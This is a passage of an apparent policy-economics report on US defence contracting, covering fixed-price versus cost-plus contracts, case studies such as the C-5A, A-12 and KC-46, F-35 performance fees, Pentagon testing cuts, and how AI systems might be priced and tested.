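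The conclusion depends on the assumptions that haggling wastes value, because only the contractor knows what a change will cost it, and that nothing is lost under cost-plus, because the buyer simply pays the bill. The second assumption favours cost-plus, given Rogerson's finding that firms can gain by adding labour to reimbursed work. The model also covers a single project, so no firm underbids to win later ones. The prospect of later projects could strengthen or weaken the conclusion, since a firm hoping for more orders might underbid but might also haggle less. The model also leaves out risk. Williamson favoured cost-plus for big weapons partly because firms could not afford the losses, whereas here complexity favours it even for a firm that could absorb any loss.

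Private owners choose contracts roughly as the theory predicts. In Northern California between 1995 and 2000, they negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential building contracts and used open competitive bidding for only 18 per cent. They were more likely to negotiate contracts for complex projects, usually on cost-plus terms. Public bodies in the same region put 97 per cent of theirs out to competitive bidding, and Bajari and colleagues suspected that this harmed the public bodies' complex projects. This evidence covers only the owners' choice of contract and does not establish that the negotiated buildings cost less. Public bodies also have to guard against favouritism more than private owners do.

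Bidders for complex infrastructure also charge a risk premium on fixed-price contracts. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* argues that this premium can outweigh the savings from stronger incentives, making a fixed price more expensive than cost-plus even if the design never changes. Defence also has the opposite problem, because bidders have often left the premium out, for the reasons in the calculation above, and then found that they needed it.

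### The C-5A and total package procurement

In the 1960s the Air Force tried to make underbidding unprofitable. Robert Charles, an assistant secretary, thought that firms bid low on development because they could recover the loss in production, when they no longer had competitors. His remedy, total package procurement, combined development and production in one competition, so each bidder had to commit to a production price before any aircraft existed. Lockheed won the contract for the C-5A, a giant transport aircraft, on these terms in 1965. Its bid of about $1.9 billion was about $400 million below Boeing's.

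The contract blocked the usual way to recover losses, but it included a formula that raised the price of the second batch of aircraft if the first cost much more than planned. In late 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, told Congress that the programme might overrun by about $2 billion. The Air Force cut its order from 115 aircraft to 81. Lockheed, which was also losing money on other military work and on a new airliner, came close to bankruptcy.

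In 1971 the Pentagon converted the contract to cost reimbursement and fixed Lockheed's loss at $200 million. The government paid the rest. The same year Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to the company, mainly because of the airliner.

The Air Force got 81 C-5A transports that could carry loads no other aircraft could, but their wings were prone to early fatigue. Lockheed had guaranteed the aircraft's weight and removed metal from the wing to meet it. Weight is easy to check on delivery, but fatigue can take years to appear. The Air Force wanted the wings to last 30,000 flying hours, tests pointed to about 8,000, and in the 1980s the government paid roughly $1.5 billion to replace them.

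Charles's diagnosis was reasonable, but his remedy failed because firms had to price production of an aircraft before anyone had designed it, and because the government could not hold Lockheed to the price without losing both the aircraft and a major supplier.

### The A-12

In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a fixed-price incentive contract to develop the A-12, a stealthy carrier-based bomber, with a target price of about $4.4 billion and a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The rival team, led by Northrop, had not submitted a final bid.

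In June 1990 the two companies told the Navy that the aircraft would be late and overweight, and that costs would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. They asked for the kind of relief Lockheed had received. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, refused, and on January 7, 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default.

The Navy had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft, and the companies had spent about $1.2 billion more without reimbursement. The two sides then fought in court for 23 years over who owed what. The companies argued, among other things, that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth from earlier secret aircraft. The courts could not examine that claim without exposing military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court declined to award money to either side. In 2014 the companies settled by giving the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding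 credits worth about $400 million.

A buyer can enforce a fixed price if it is willing to go without the product. Cheney was willing, and both sides bore the loss. The contractors also said that the buyer, not they, knew how hard the job was, which is the reverse of the usual hidden-information problem.

### The KC-46

In 2011 Boeing beat the European company EADS to the contract for the Air Force's new refuelling tanker, which it based on its 767 airliner. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Aircraft* (2012) described a $4.4 billion fixed-price incentive contract for development, with the government's share of any extra cost limited to about $500 million. Boeing would pay all costs above a ceiling of $4.9 billion.

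This is one of the clearest cases of underbidding to win on the public record. Boeing expected from the start to lose money on the first phase. A spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* said that no law stopped a company from bidding below its own expected cost, and that taxpayers had saved money as a result. The magazine also reported that the chairman of EADS's American arm called the offer "extremely lowball", while Boeing called it "aggressive but responsible". The reported overrun above the ceiling was then about $300 million. GAO later noted that the government also expected development costs to exceed the ceiling.

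The actual loss was more than 25 times that. By January 2026 Boeing had recorded another $565 million charge, bringing its losses on the tanker to more than $8 billion, according to Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* (2026) puts the total at over $7 billion, and Everstine's *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* (2026) puts it at $9.55 billion. The causes included a strike, the rising cost of building the 767 and extra engineers on the production line. A planned loss of a few hundred million dollars explains very little of this. Boeing's larger mistake was to promise a price for work it did not understand, which it might have done even without hoping for follow-on orders.

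Boeing's shareholders have borne most, but not all, of the loss. In 2019 GAO estimated that the Air Force would pay more than $300 million towards fixing the tanker's defects. Part of that was for the boom, the rigid pipe that the tanker lowers to the receiving aircraft. The boom was too stiff for the light A-10 to push against, but Boeing had built it to a standard the Air Force had accepted, so the Air Force had to pay for a softer one as a contract change. The Air Force withheld 20 per cent of the payment on each aircraft until Boeing fixed the defects that were its own responsibility.

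Delivery was also slow. The contract called for the first batch of tankers by 2017, but the Air Force received its first one in 2019. *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it had 116 of a planned 188 by November 2026. The replacement for the cameras and screens that operators use to guide the boom had slipped from October 2025 to 2028. Boeing was paying for much of this repair work itself, so it had less to gain from speed than a firm that would be paid on completion.

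The Air Force now plans to buy 75 more tankers from Boeing without competition. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, has called the present deal "a bad contract for the last decade" and the next one an opportunity "where we get to reprice". That sounds like the follow-on margin in the worked case, but Boeing would need to make about $107 million on each aircraft to recover $8 billion, and the final lot under the old contract cost about $187 million an aircraft. Underbidding has therefore almost certainly lost Boeing money overall, even if the next price is a good one for the company. The Air Force also still has some leverage, since it has said it will not complete the deal until Boeing fixes the vision system and other faults.

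Boeing took similar risks on other contracts. In August and September 2018 it won contracts for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker for aircraft carriers, and the T-7A training jet, and that October it recorded a $691 million charge on the two, which it described as planned investment. Both were still losing money six years later, when they were among five programmes behind a $1.7 billion charge for the last quarter of 2024, according to Defense One's *Boeing’s defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter* (2025). The other three were the KC-46, NASA's Starliner capsule and the new Air Force One. Boeing had lost about $2.8 billion on the presidential aircraft alone by July 2026, according to Walsh's *Boeing’s Air Force One Program Faces Another $280 Million Loss* (2026). Boeing (2026) reported that its defence unit lost $5.4 billion from operations in 2024.

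A Department of Defense (2004) inspector general's review of an earlier plan to lease 767 tankers from Boeing had already found that a fixed price was the wrong type of contract for initial development, and that cost or fixed-price incentive terms would be better. The 2011 contract had incentive terms, but its ceiling was so close to the target that it soon worked like an ordinary fixed-price contract.

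### Launch services

Fixed prices have worked well for rocket launches. In April 2016 the Air Force agreed to pay SpaceX $82.7 million to launch a GPS satellite, about 40 per cent less than officials had expected, and SpaceX put the satellite into orbit in December 2018. Competition does not fully explain the price. The only established rival, United Launch Alliance, had declined to bid, although SpaceX did not know it would be the only bidder when it prepared its offer.

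The nature of the product helps more. A launch is easy to specify by the satellite's mass, its orbit and the launch date. Radar can confirm whether the satellite arrived, and the required orbit does not change after signing. SpaceX had also finished most of the development of its Falcon 9 rocket, using its own money and fixed payments from NASA, and was selling the same launches to commercial satellite operators. By 2016, the Air Force was buying a simple product in Bajari and Tadelis's terms, although the rocket itself was complex.

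NASA's astronaut flights are a harder test, because the companies had to develop a spacecraft at a fixed price. In 2014 the agency hired SpaceX for $2.6 billion and Boeing for $4.2 billion to do the same job. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing did so in 2024, but its capsule returned without them, and by then the company had lost well over a billion dollars. NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep the company in the programme.

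The contract type therefore cannot explain the difference between success and failure. SpaceX had already built and flown a cargo version of its capsule, so its bid had to account for fewer unknowns. NASA had bought capsules from two companies, so it could wait while Boeing struggled. Neither the Air Force with its tanker nor the Navy with its bomber had that option.

### Executive Order 14402

On April 30, 2026, President Trump made fixed-price contracts the default across the federal government. Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024.

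A contracting officer who wants any other type of contract must now justify it in writing to the head of the agency. Above a certain value the agency head must also approve it:

| Agency | Approval needed above |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | $100 million |
| NASA | $35 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $25 million |
| All others | $10 million |

Agency heads can delegate this approval only to non-career staff, who in practice are political appointees. If a contract mixes pricing types, only the part without a fixed price counts towards the threshold, so an office could avoid the approval by fixing the price of enough of the work to stay below it.

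Besides research and early development, the approval rule exempts emergencies, major disasters and contingency operations, which could cover much of wartime buying. Officers must still write the justification in these cases. The order broadly follows the economists' advice, since it applies most strongly to routine services and production and leaves most early development alone. It would not force the Pentagon to repeat the A-12, though the Pentagon could still choose to.

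The order also required agencies to review their ten largest contracts without fixed prices by July 29 and to renegotiate them where practicable, with the same exceptions. The government's procurement policy office had until August 28 to propose permanent changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

There is little evidence of what officials then did. Agencies report their figures twice a year to the White House budget office, and the order does not require anyone to publish them. By September, Crowder (2026) was treating fixed prices as the new default and warning contractors about the cost risk they were taking on, in *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon*. Crowder works for Unanet, which sells accounting software to those contractors, so the warning is better evidence of what the industry expected than of how many contracts had changed.

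Past attempts to favour fixed-price contracts give some reason for doubt. Faegre Drinker's *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts* (2026) notes that earlier administrations had similar policies with mixed results. Congress also wrote a preference for fixed prices into the Pentagon's rules at the end of 2016 and repealed it five years later.

The order has a larger gap where the buyer has no alternative supplier. A fixed price for the next 75 tankers would satisfy the order however high the price was. The contractor would have a real incentive to cut costs, but a high price would mean the Air Force had already paid for the savings.

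### Fixed prices for AI

AI companies already underbid for government work. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its ChatGPT Enterprise service to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price, and Google charged 47 cents. These prices could not cover the cost of supplying a large organisation, so the companies were accepting a loss to get their products into government offices in the hope of later sales.

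Whether underbidding pays depends on how easily agencies can switch suppliers. In the worked example, if the chance of follow-on work falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected $50 million gain becomes a $10 million loss. The Pentagon's quick move away from Anthropic suggests that general-purpose models are relatively easy to replace, which should make underbidding on them less attractive. Firms that supply the platform around the model can expect to stay, so a very low first price from one of them deserves more suspicion.

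Fixed-price contracts for military AI also make it unclear when the seller has delivered. Suppose a company agrees to supply, for $20 million, a model that finds 90 per cent of the enemy drones in an agreed set of videos. The model passes the test and the company is paid. Four months later the enemy changes its airframes, and the model finds only 65 per cent. The company has done what it promised, so retraining the model counts as a change to the contract. If the company holds the training data and code, it is in a strong position to charge a high price for that change.

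An enemy that understands what a model detects will change its behaviour to make the model fail, whereas the surprises builders face, such as bad soil, are not deliberate. Over a few years of war, the original description will almost certainly leave something out, and on Bajari and Tadelis's reasoning a single fixed price for the model's whole life is then a poor choice.

The buyer could make the company guarantee 90 per cent accuracy in recognising drones for three years, however the enemy's drones change. Suppose each retraining costs the company $1 million, and that a quiet war requiring two retrainings and an active war requiring ten are equally likely. The average cost is $6 million, but a company that cannot afford a loss will ask for close to $10 million. It will also have a reason to argue that a new enemy aircraft does not count as a drone under the contract, to avoid retraining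 the model.

A better arrangement is probably a fixed price for each retraining, with no set number of retrainings. In this example, the military would pay $1.2 million per retraining, or $7.2 million on average. The company would keep whatever it saves by automating the work. The military would carry the risk of needing more retrainings, which it can judge better because it knows more about the threat and decides where to send the system. However, a company paid per retraining gains from a model that loses accuracy quickly. The military can limit this incentive with a warranty that requires the company to retrain for free if accuracy drops on the kinds of data that existed at signing.

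Such a warranty only works if both sides can establish what those data were. When a model fails on a classified sensor, the company can claim that the military supplied unrepresentative images, and the military can claim that the company trained the model badly. The A-12 dispute over stealth was similar, and secrecy could make this kind of dispute just as hard to settle. Sealing a sample of the images when the contract is signed would cost almost nothing compared with such a dispute.

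The executive order may have little effect on this part of the market. It applies to the contract types in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which does not cover the other transaction agreements the Pentagon used for its 2025 awards to AI companies. Custom development under an ordinary contract will often count as research, and the contracting officer will need only a written justification to avoid a fixed price. An officer who wants to skip that paperwork might set a fixed price for a vaguely described model, which would leave the company free to decide what counts as delivery.

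The military could also buy the first model at a fixed price and have its own engineers retrain it, instead of buying the changes. An earlier version of Bajari and Tadelis's paper, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), concluded that making a product in-house becomes better than buying it as the product gets more complex, because an employer can redirect its own staff without renegotiating a contract. The same ease of making changes favours cost-plus contracts. The military would need engineers who can do the work, whom it struggles to hire, and the right to use the company's training code and data. It would have to secure that right before signing, while there were still other bidders.

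## Performance fees, demonstrations and testing

The Pentagon often adds fees to a contract's basic price to reward things that a plain cost-plus or fixed-price contract leaves out, such as punctual delivery, few defects or aircraft that are ready to fly. These fees are only as useful as the measurements behind them, because a firm works towards whatever the buyer measures. Sometimes the firm also does the measuring. Likewise, a guarantee that a model will find 90 per cent of enemy drones is only as reliable as the test behind it.

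### Rewarding one task out of several

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard account of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker or firm divides limited attention among several tasks, some of which the buyer can measure better than others. Rewarding one task raises the opportunity cost of the others, because the firm could have used the time spent on them to earn the fee.

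A hypothetical firm has ten engineers working on a model that recognises vehicles. They can raise its score on an agreed test or make it work in conditions the test does not cover, such as smoke and snow. The buyer offers $1 million for each point the model scores above 80.

| Engineers | Test score | Accuracy in the field | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on each task | 88 | 80 | $8m |
| All ten on the test | 90 | 60 | $10m |

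The fee earns the firm an extra $2 million if it puts everyone on the test, which leaves the soldiers with a system that is 20 points less accurate. Without the fee, the firm would earn the same either way and have no reason to refuse an officer who asked for an even split.

The buyer could correct this by adding a fee for field accuracy, and in the example anything above $100,000 a point would be enough. But field accuracy is hard for the buyer to measure, and a firm will want extra pay for accepting a fee that depends partly on luck. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a buyer who cannot measure an important task should weaken the reward for the tasks it can measure, sometimes to nothing. Their example was teachers, who have less reason to encourage curiosity if they are paid by their pupils' test scores.

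On this reasoning, a fee should at least increase whatever it rewards. In the F-35 programme, the Pentagon paid fees for punctuality, but punctuality got worse.

### The F-35 delivery fees

Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023, according to a GAO review published in September 2025. While the delays grew, the programme paid the company hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees meant partly to reward on-time delivery.

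The fee rules partly explain this. Under the contract for production lots 12 to 14, Lockheed could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the punctuality fee, though the amount fell each day. The company earned a large percentage of the available fee on lots 13 and 14, which it delivered between 2021 and 2024. It also received a base profit, calculated as a percentage of the aircraft's cost. The exact amounts are commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much a day's delay cost the company.

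A sliding scale gives a firm that is certain to miss the due date a reason to hurry, because it loses the fee gradually rather than all at once. If a $600,000 fee falls by $10,000 a day, a firm that is ten days late still has $500,000 to protect. After day 60 the fee is gone, and a delay of 300 days costs the firm no more in fees than one of 61. The average aircraft delivered in 2024 was 238 days late, far beyond that point. Most of the punctuality money therefore probably went to aircraft that were modestly late, and headlines that put the bonuses next to the 238-day average can mislead.

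The handling of fees for lots 15 to 17 is harder to defend. The original contract again offered a punctuality fee, this time for aircraft delivered up to 75 days late. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers the Pentagon's contracts, projected that Lockheed would not earn the vast majority of it. The programme office then changed the contract so that the company could earn some of the money in other ways. It redirected over $100 million to software laboratories, and over $100 million more to repairs, hardware and test equipment for the upgrade that was holding up the aircraft.

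Officials said they were directing the money at the causes of the delay. That may have been sensible, because a fee that a firm has already lost no longer motivates it. But it also showed Lockheed that the Pentagon might replace a lost fee with a new one, which weakens the incentive that future fees provide. GAO pointed out that the programme could have kept the money.

### The TR-3 upgrade

The upgrade was Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of new processors, memory and software. The aircraft needs it for a larger modernisation called Block 4, which includes new weapons and radar improvements. TR-3 was about three years behind schedule. A supplier had started building the main processor before its design was mature, and delivered too few units, late and with faults. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably, and it also had problems with the radar and cockpit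 displays. The final stage of the production line was also short of ordinary parts, with more than 4,000 shortages in February 2025, twice the historic average.

A fee for on-time delivery can do little about an immature processor, because the decisions that caused the delay were made years before the delivery date. The Pentagon made some of those decisions. It kept planning high production rates although TR-3 was not ready and suppliers could not keep up.

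The programme also lowered its standard for accepting aircraft. For a year it refused new aircraft that lacked a working upgrade, and Lockheed parked them at its own sites. In July 2024, officials began to accept aircraft that could train pilots but not fight, because they were worried about having more than 100 fighters in storage. By May 2025 they had accepted 174, withholding about $5 million on each. Officials described the first of these as a form of "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that customers find useful. GAO disagreed, because the military was paying most of the price of a combat aircraft for one that could not fight.

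In June 2025 Lockheed executives announced a finished, combat-capable version of TR-3, while GAO did not expect combat-capable deliveries until 2026. Defense One's *The jets were late. Lockheed got on-time bonuses anyway* reports that when asked about the difference, the company replied that it had completed all the hardware and software "that support the TR-3 contract". The company's reply and GAO's forecast could both be true, because a firm can complete everything a contract requires before a squadron can use the result.

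### Engines, upkeep and the missing 2026 report

The engine contract fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument more closely. In 2024, Pratt & Whitney, part of RTX, delivered all 123 of its F-35 engines late, by an average of 155 days, up from 68 in 2023. Its contract paid fees for passing quality tests and keeping engine assembly time low, and deducted penalties for lateness. The company did well on quality and assembly time. The penalties on lots 14 to 16 came to over $10 million, but the assembly fees alone more than covered them.

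The company improved assembly time, which was easiest to improve because it is largely within the company's control. Punctuality depends on suppliers, whose late parts were delaying the start of production by four months. The late engines had not yet held up any aircraft, so the consequences were mild in this case.

Between 2020 and 2023, the F-35 programme's upkeep contracts paid fees based on the share of aircraft able to perform all their missions, but set the minimum for earning a fee below what the military services required, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). That share fell from 38 to 25 per cent between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years. Shortages of spare parts explain much of the low readiness, so a higher minimum would not have fixed it, but it would have reduced the fees paid. A separate audit, described in Stassis's *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness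 rate of F-35s* (2025), also criticised the Pentagon's payments to the company despite poor performance.

In 2025 GAO made six recommendations on F-35 production and modernisation. One was to re-evaluate the fees so that they would achieve the schedule the Pentagon wanted, and another was to check how many aircraft Lockheed could actually build. The Pentagon agreed with both and said it would continue to evaluate these areas, but named no new action. GAO replied that the existing practice had caused the problem. In February 2026 the Pentagon said it would finish re-evaluating the fees by September and, if a new fee structure worked, extend it to other F-35 contracts. GAO lists the fee recommendation as open.

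The public cannot check what has happened to deliveries since then, because only the title of GAO's next review, completed in June 2026, has been released. The Pentagon decided that the review contained "controlled unclassified information", a label that restricts distribution without making a document secret. Congress's four defence committees, which oversee the programme, received the full text, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Partner countries may not have access to it. The British government, which buys the F-35 and helps to pay for it, told Parliament in September that it had not seen the report, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026).

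### Why an AI score can mislead

The accuracy of an AI system is harder to establish than whether an aircraft is late, because a single accuracy figure depends on the inputs the testers used.

Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty images. The seller tests it on 10,000 images, half of which contain a vehicle. In the field, only one image in 200 contains one.

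| | Seller's test | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a vehicle | 5,000 | 50 |
| Vehicles found | 4,750 | about 48 |
| False alarms | 250 | about 498 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 95% | about 9% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, and the seller could truthfully claim that 95 per cent of its alerts were correct. But an analyst in the field would find that ten out of eleven alerts were wrong, and might start to ignore them or approve them without looking.

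Repeated testing can also make a model look better than it is. If a firm has 20 versions of a model, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time, and tries each on a different set of 100 images, luck alone will spread the scores by several points, and the best will typically be about 87 per cent. A firm that reports only that score misleads the buyer about the model's accuracy, even though the score is real. Scores also rise if some of the test images, or images very like them, were in the training data, and often only the seller can check this.

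In a demonstration, the seller can choose the site, the weather and the targets, rehearse beforehand and keep engineers nearby to restart the system. Even an honest demonstration is a small sample. A drone that completes its mission in only 55 per cent of attempts will succeed five times in a row about once in every 20 tries, so five perfect flights do not rule out a very unreliable drone. Those flights are even weaker evidence if the firm left out failed ones.

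A seller can overstate a system's accuracy without committing fraud. Each choice of images, version or weather for a test can be defended on its own, but the seller has a reason to make each one in its own favour, because a low score could lose it the contract while the army bears the consequences of an overestimate. Competition can make this worse, since a firm that reports 60 per cent accuracy in snow will look worse than a rival that reports 90 per cent on clear days. The buyer can address this by running the test itself. It can choose images that roughly match the mix soldiers will meet, keep them from the sellers, and give every bidder the same number of attempts.

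### The Army's augmented-reality headset

A buyer that controls the test must also decide what counts as passing. Four years into Microsoft's work on the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) headset, the Army had still not set that standard. The deal was an other transaction agreement potentially worth $22 billion.

The headset made many of the soldiers who tried it unwell. Representative Robert Wittman told a congressional hearing that most of them had reported at least one physical impairment, according to Toh and Gledhill. The test exposed a serious defect, but without an agreed minimum standard, there was no set point at which poor results would oblige the Army to stop or Microsoft to start again.

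By October 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype. It had announced that Anduril would take over the contract from Microsoft and use AI to improve the headset, but had not disclosed how it would change its testing standards. A more capable supplier may well build a better headset, but if the Army has still not set a minimum standard, Anduril can treat each disappointing trial as a reason for another version, as Microsoft could.

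The Army spent only about 7 per cent of the possible total. That total was a ceiling, and the Army could hold back the big production orders while soldiers disliked the product. Rogerson's theory of production prizes relies on the same protection, which here limited the loss. Most of the fault lies with the Army, since there was no standard for Microsoft to meet.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

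Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The director's office approves and oversees the military services' operational tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

On May 27, 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In the memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

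Accounts of the office's size before the cuts range from 82 to 126 civilians. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, which works out at about three per civilian before the cuts and about four in January 2026. If the number of programmes had stayed at 265, the January figure would have been almost six.

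The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or weapons they did not know enough about, and that the risk of soldiers receiving equipment with undocumented flaws had grown. The end of a support contract also cut off their access to test data for about two months. These staff have an interest in the size of their office, and their warning is a prediction rather than a record of failures. It is still plausible, because generalists cannot easily replace specialists in missile defence or electronic warfare.

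The cuts matter most where the law leaves oversight to the office's discretion. In February 2026 the office had only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes on its list, and its staff worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid operational tests. These figures come from a letter to Hegseth by Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Representative Donald Norcross (Sen. Warren's office, 2026), who are critics of the reorganisation but took the numbers from GAO. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. Congress has meanwhile required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

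By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports on test results from its website. Terrill (2026) also describes the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The reports were one of the few places where readers outside government could compare a manufacturer's claims with a tester's findings.

### Who may run the tests

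For major weapons programmes, federal law has long kept the contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. Contractors do run many of the earlier developmental tests, which help engineers find faults. This division makes sense because a firm that ignores a fault during development hurts only its own product, but it could gain by hiding one from a buyer who is deciding whether to order hundreds.

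The division between the two stages of testing is weaker for AI, because the Pentagon buys much of it as prototypes, outside the major programmes that the law was written for. A 2025 Senate bill proposed an alternative testing route that would have relied substantially on companies' own tests and blurred the line between the stages. Toh and Gledhill objected that this would make it harder for the services to distinguish a fault that engineers can fix from an idea that does not work. Their objection is stronger for AI than for a truck, because the supplier of a model may disclose little about how it was trained.

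Official reviews of testing have mostly looked at weapons in general. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies often did not involve testers early or build in regular feedback from users. Both practices matter particularly for a model that changes every few months. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven fully and five partly and rejected one. According to the letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon had not carried out any of the 13 by August 2026.

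### The argument that testing delays useful software

Defenders of lighter testing have a reasonable case. If a seller releases a new model every six months and testers need three months with each one, soldiers will be using an outdated version half the time. During a war, the old version may miss drones that the new one would catch. A full operational test also makes less sense for software that engineers can correct overnight than for an aircraft wing like the C-5A's. GAO's advice to test in short rounds, with users involved throughout, is consistent with part of this argument.

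The evidence that testing causes the long delays is weaker. Toh and Gledhill report that former acquisition officials traced many delays to too little testing. TR-3 supports the officials' view. The aircraft were delayed because the software did not work, and without the tests pilots would have received them sooner but still been unable to fight with them.

A short test can also be independent of the seller. The military could run each new version of a model through its own hidden images in a few hours, and save the long trials with soldiers for larger changes, such as letting the software select targets by itself. It would have to replace the images regularly and tell the seller little more than whether the model had passed. Otherwise the seller could keep submitting versions until one passed by chance. This would remove most of the delay without giving the seller control of the result.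 It needs people who can assemble the images and judge borderline cases, which is a reason to regret losing so many testers just as the Pentagon buys more AI.

### Paying vendors from the savings

In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI office began a pilot that pays companies for savings, which sellers cannot stage in a demonstration. It signed an other transaction agreement, worth up to $100 million in the first year, with Red Cell Partners, a venture firm that builds and funds technology companies. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Red Cell pays the initial costs and its companies earn money only if they can prove they have saved the Pentagon money. A Red Cell spokesperson gave a hypothetical example in which an AI "audit agent" lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts, and the company that made it receives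 a percentage of the savings.

Paying a company from the savings it produces reverses the incentive in a cost-plus contract. The company gains from using AI to reduce hours and bears the loss if its tool does not work. Hospitals and energy users already buy some services this way.

The drawback is that the saving from a cancelled contract is easier to measure than the quality of the work that replaces it. Suppose the Air Force ends a $10 million consulting contract and the company receives a hypothetical 30 per cent of the saving. The company earns $3 million and the Air Force appears to be $7 million better off. If the agent then misses $5 million of errors that the consultants would have caught, the Air Force gains only $2 million, but the company keeps its $3 million. The errors may not be found for years, if ever.

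Calculating the savings requires guessing what the Pentagon would have spent otherwise. It was already cancelling consulting contracts before the pilot. If it would have cut this one to $4 million anyway, the real saving is $4 million, and a fee based on the full $10 million takes three-quarters of that. The company therefore has a strong incentive to pick contracts that were about to end and to favour high estimates of what they would have cost.

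Red Cell's companies can also sell continuing services after the first savings, by which time the consultants may have gone. Starting for free and charging later resembles underbidding to win a contract, so the Pentagon should agree the later price at the start. A larger problem with paying companies only from savings is that many useful military tools save no money. Software that warns a ship's crew of a missile ten seconds earlier doesn't eliminate any contracts, so a company paid this way would not build it.

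A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department would judge the pilot on "mission outcomes" as well as cost, but the vendors' pay still depends on the savings. If the department held back part of each payment for a year or two, until independent auditors had rechecked a sample of the agent's work, the vendors would have a reason to care about the errors too.

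## Dependence on one buyer, lobbying and exports

Prices, fees and tests affect how a firm behaves on its current contracts. A firm that sells most of its output to one government also has to worry about whether it will get another contract, because if the government cancels a bomber, the firm has no commercial customers for it. It therefore has a reason to protect its existing programmes by improving them, lobbying for them or selling them abroad, even when the military would be better off with something new.

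### How dependent the primes are

The established primes differ more in how much they depend on the US government than their reputation suggests. The table gives their 2025 sales, from Northrop Grumman's *Segments Disclosure*, Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, General Dynamics' *Form 10-K* (2026), RTX's *Segment Financial Data* and Boeing's *Segment and Revenue Information*. In "foreign military sales", the US government signs the contract to buy American weapons for a foreign government. The table counts these sales as foreign, except at Boeing, whose US figure includes them.

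| Prime | Sales in 2025 | From the US government | From foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | $42.0bn | 84% | 14% |
| Lockheed Martin | $75.0bn | 72% | up to 28% |
| General Dynamics | $52.6bn | 66% | 10% |
| RTX | $88.6bn | 38% | 14% |
| Boeing | $89.5bn | 35% | 7% (defence unit only, partly counted in the 35%) |

Lockheed Martin's largest programme, the F-35, brought in 27 per cent of its sales, or about $20 billion. General Dynamics earned $12.6 billion, or 24 per cent of its revenue, from two classes of nuclear submarine. RTX's biggest commercial customer is Airbus, at about 14 per cent of sales. Northrop Grumman builds the B-21 bomber and the Sentinel nuclear missile, but the proportions in its *Form 10-K* imply that roughly 30 per cent of its work is secret, so outsiders cannot rank its programmes with much confidence.

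Boeing and RTX have large commercial businesses but don't obviously do better defence work than the other prime contractors, which suggests that dependence on one buyer isn't enough to explain poor work. Boeing lost billions on its tanker, and in 2024 RTX delivered every F-35 engine late. One explanation is that a parent company's airline customers make little difference to its defence managers. Boeing's defence unit took 91 per cent of its revenue from the US government, including foreign military sales. Raytheon, the RTX business that makes missiles and radars, sold only $76 million of its $27.9 billion to commercial customers. Boeing's commercial business may even have made its low tanker bid easier, since only a firm with other income can afford to underbid on that scale.

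The military units of these companies spend a smaller share of sales on self-funded research and development than the commercial units do. At RTX, Raytheon spent 1.7 per cent in 2025, while Collins Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney, which have large airline businesses, spent 4.3 and 3.1 per cent. Boeing's defence unit spent 3.2 per cent and its airliner unit 5.3 per cent. This is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks, because the Pentagon pays for much military research directly, while airlines do not do so for Airbus or Boeing. But it does mean that new military products depend heavily on what the Pentagon already wants to fund.

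### The replacement effect

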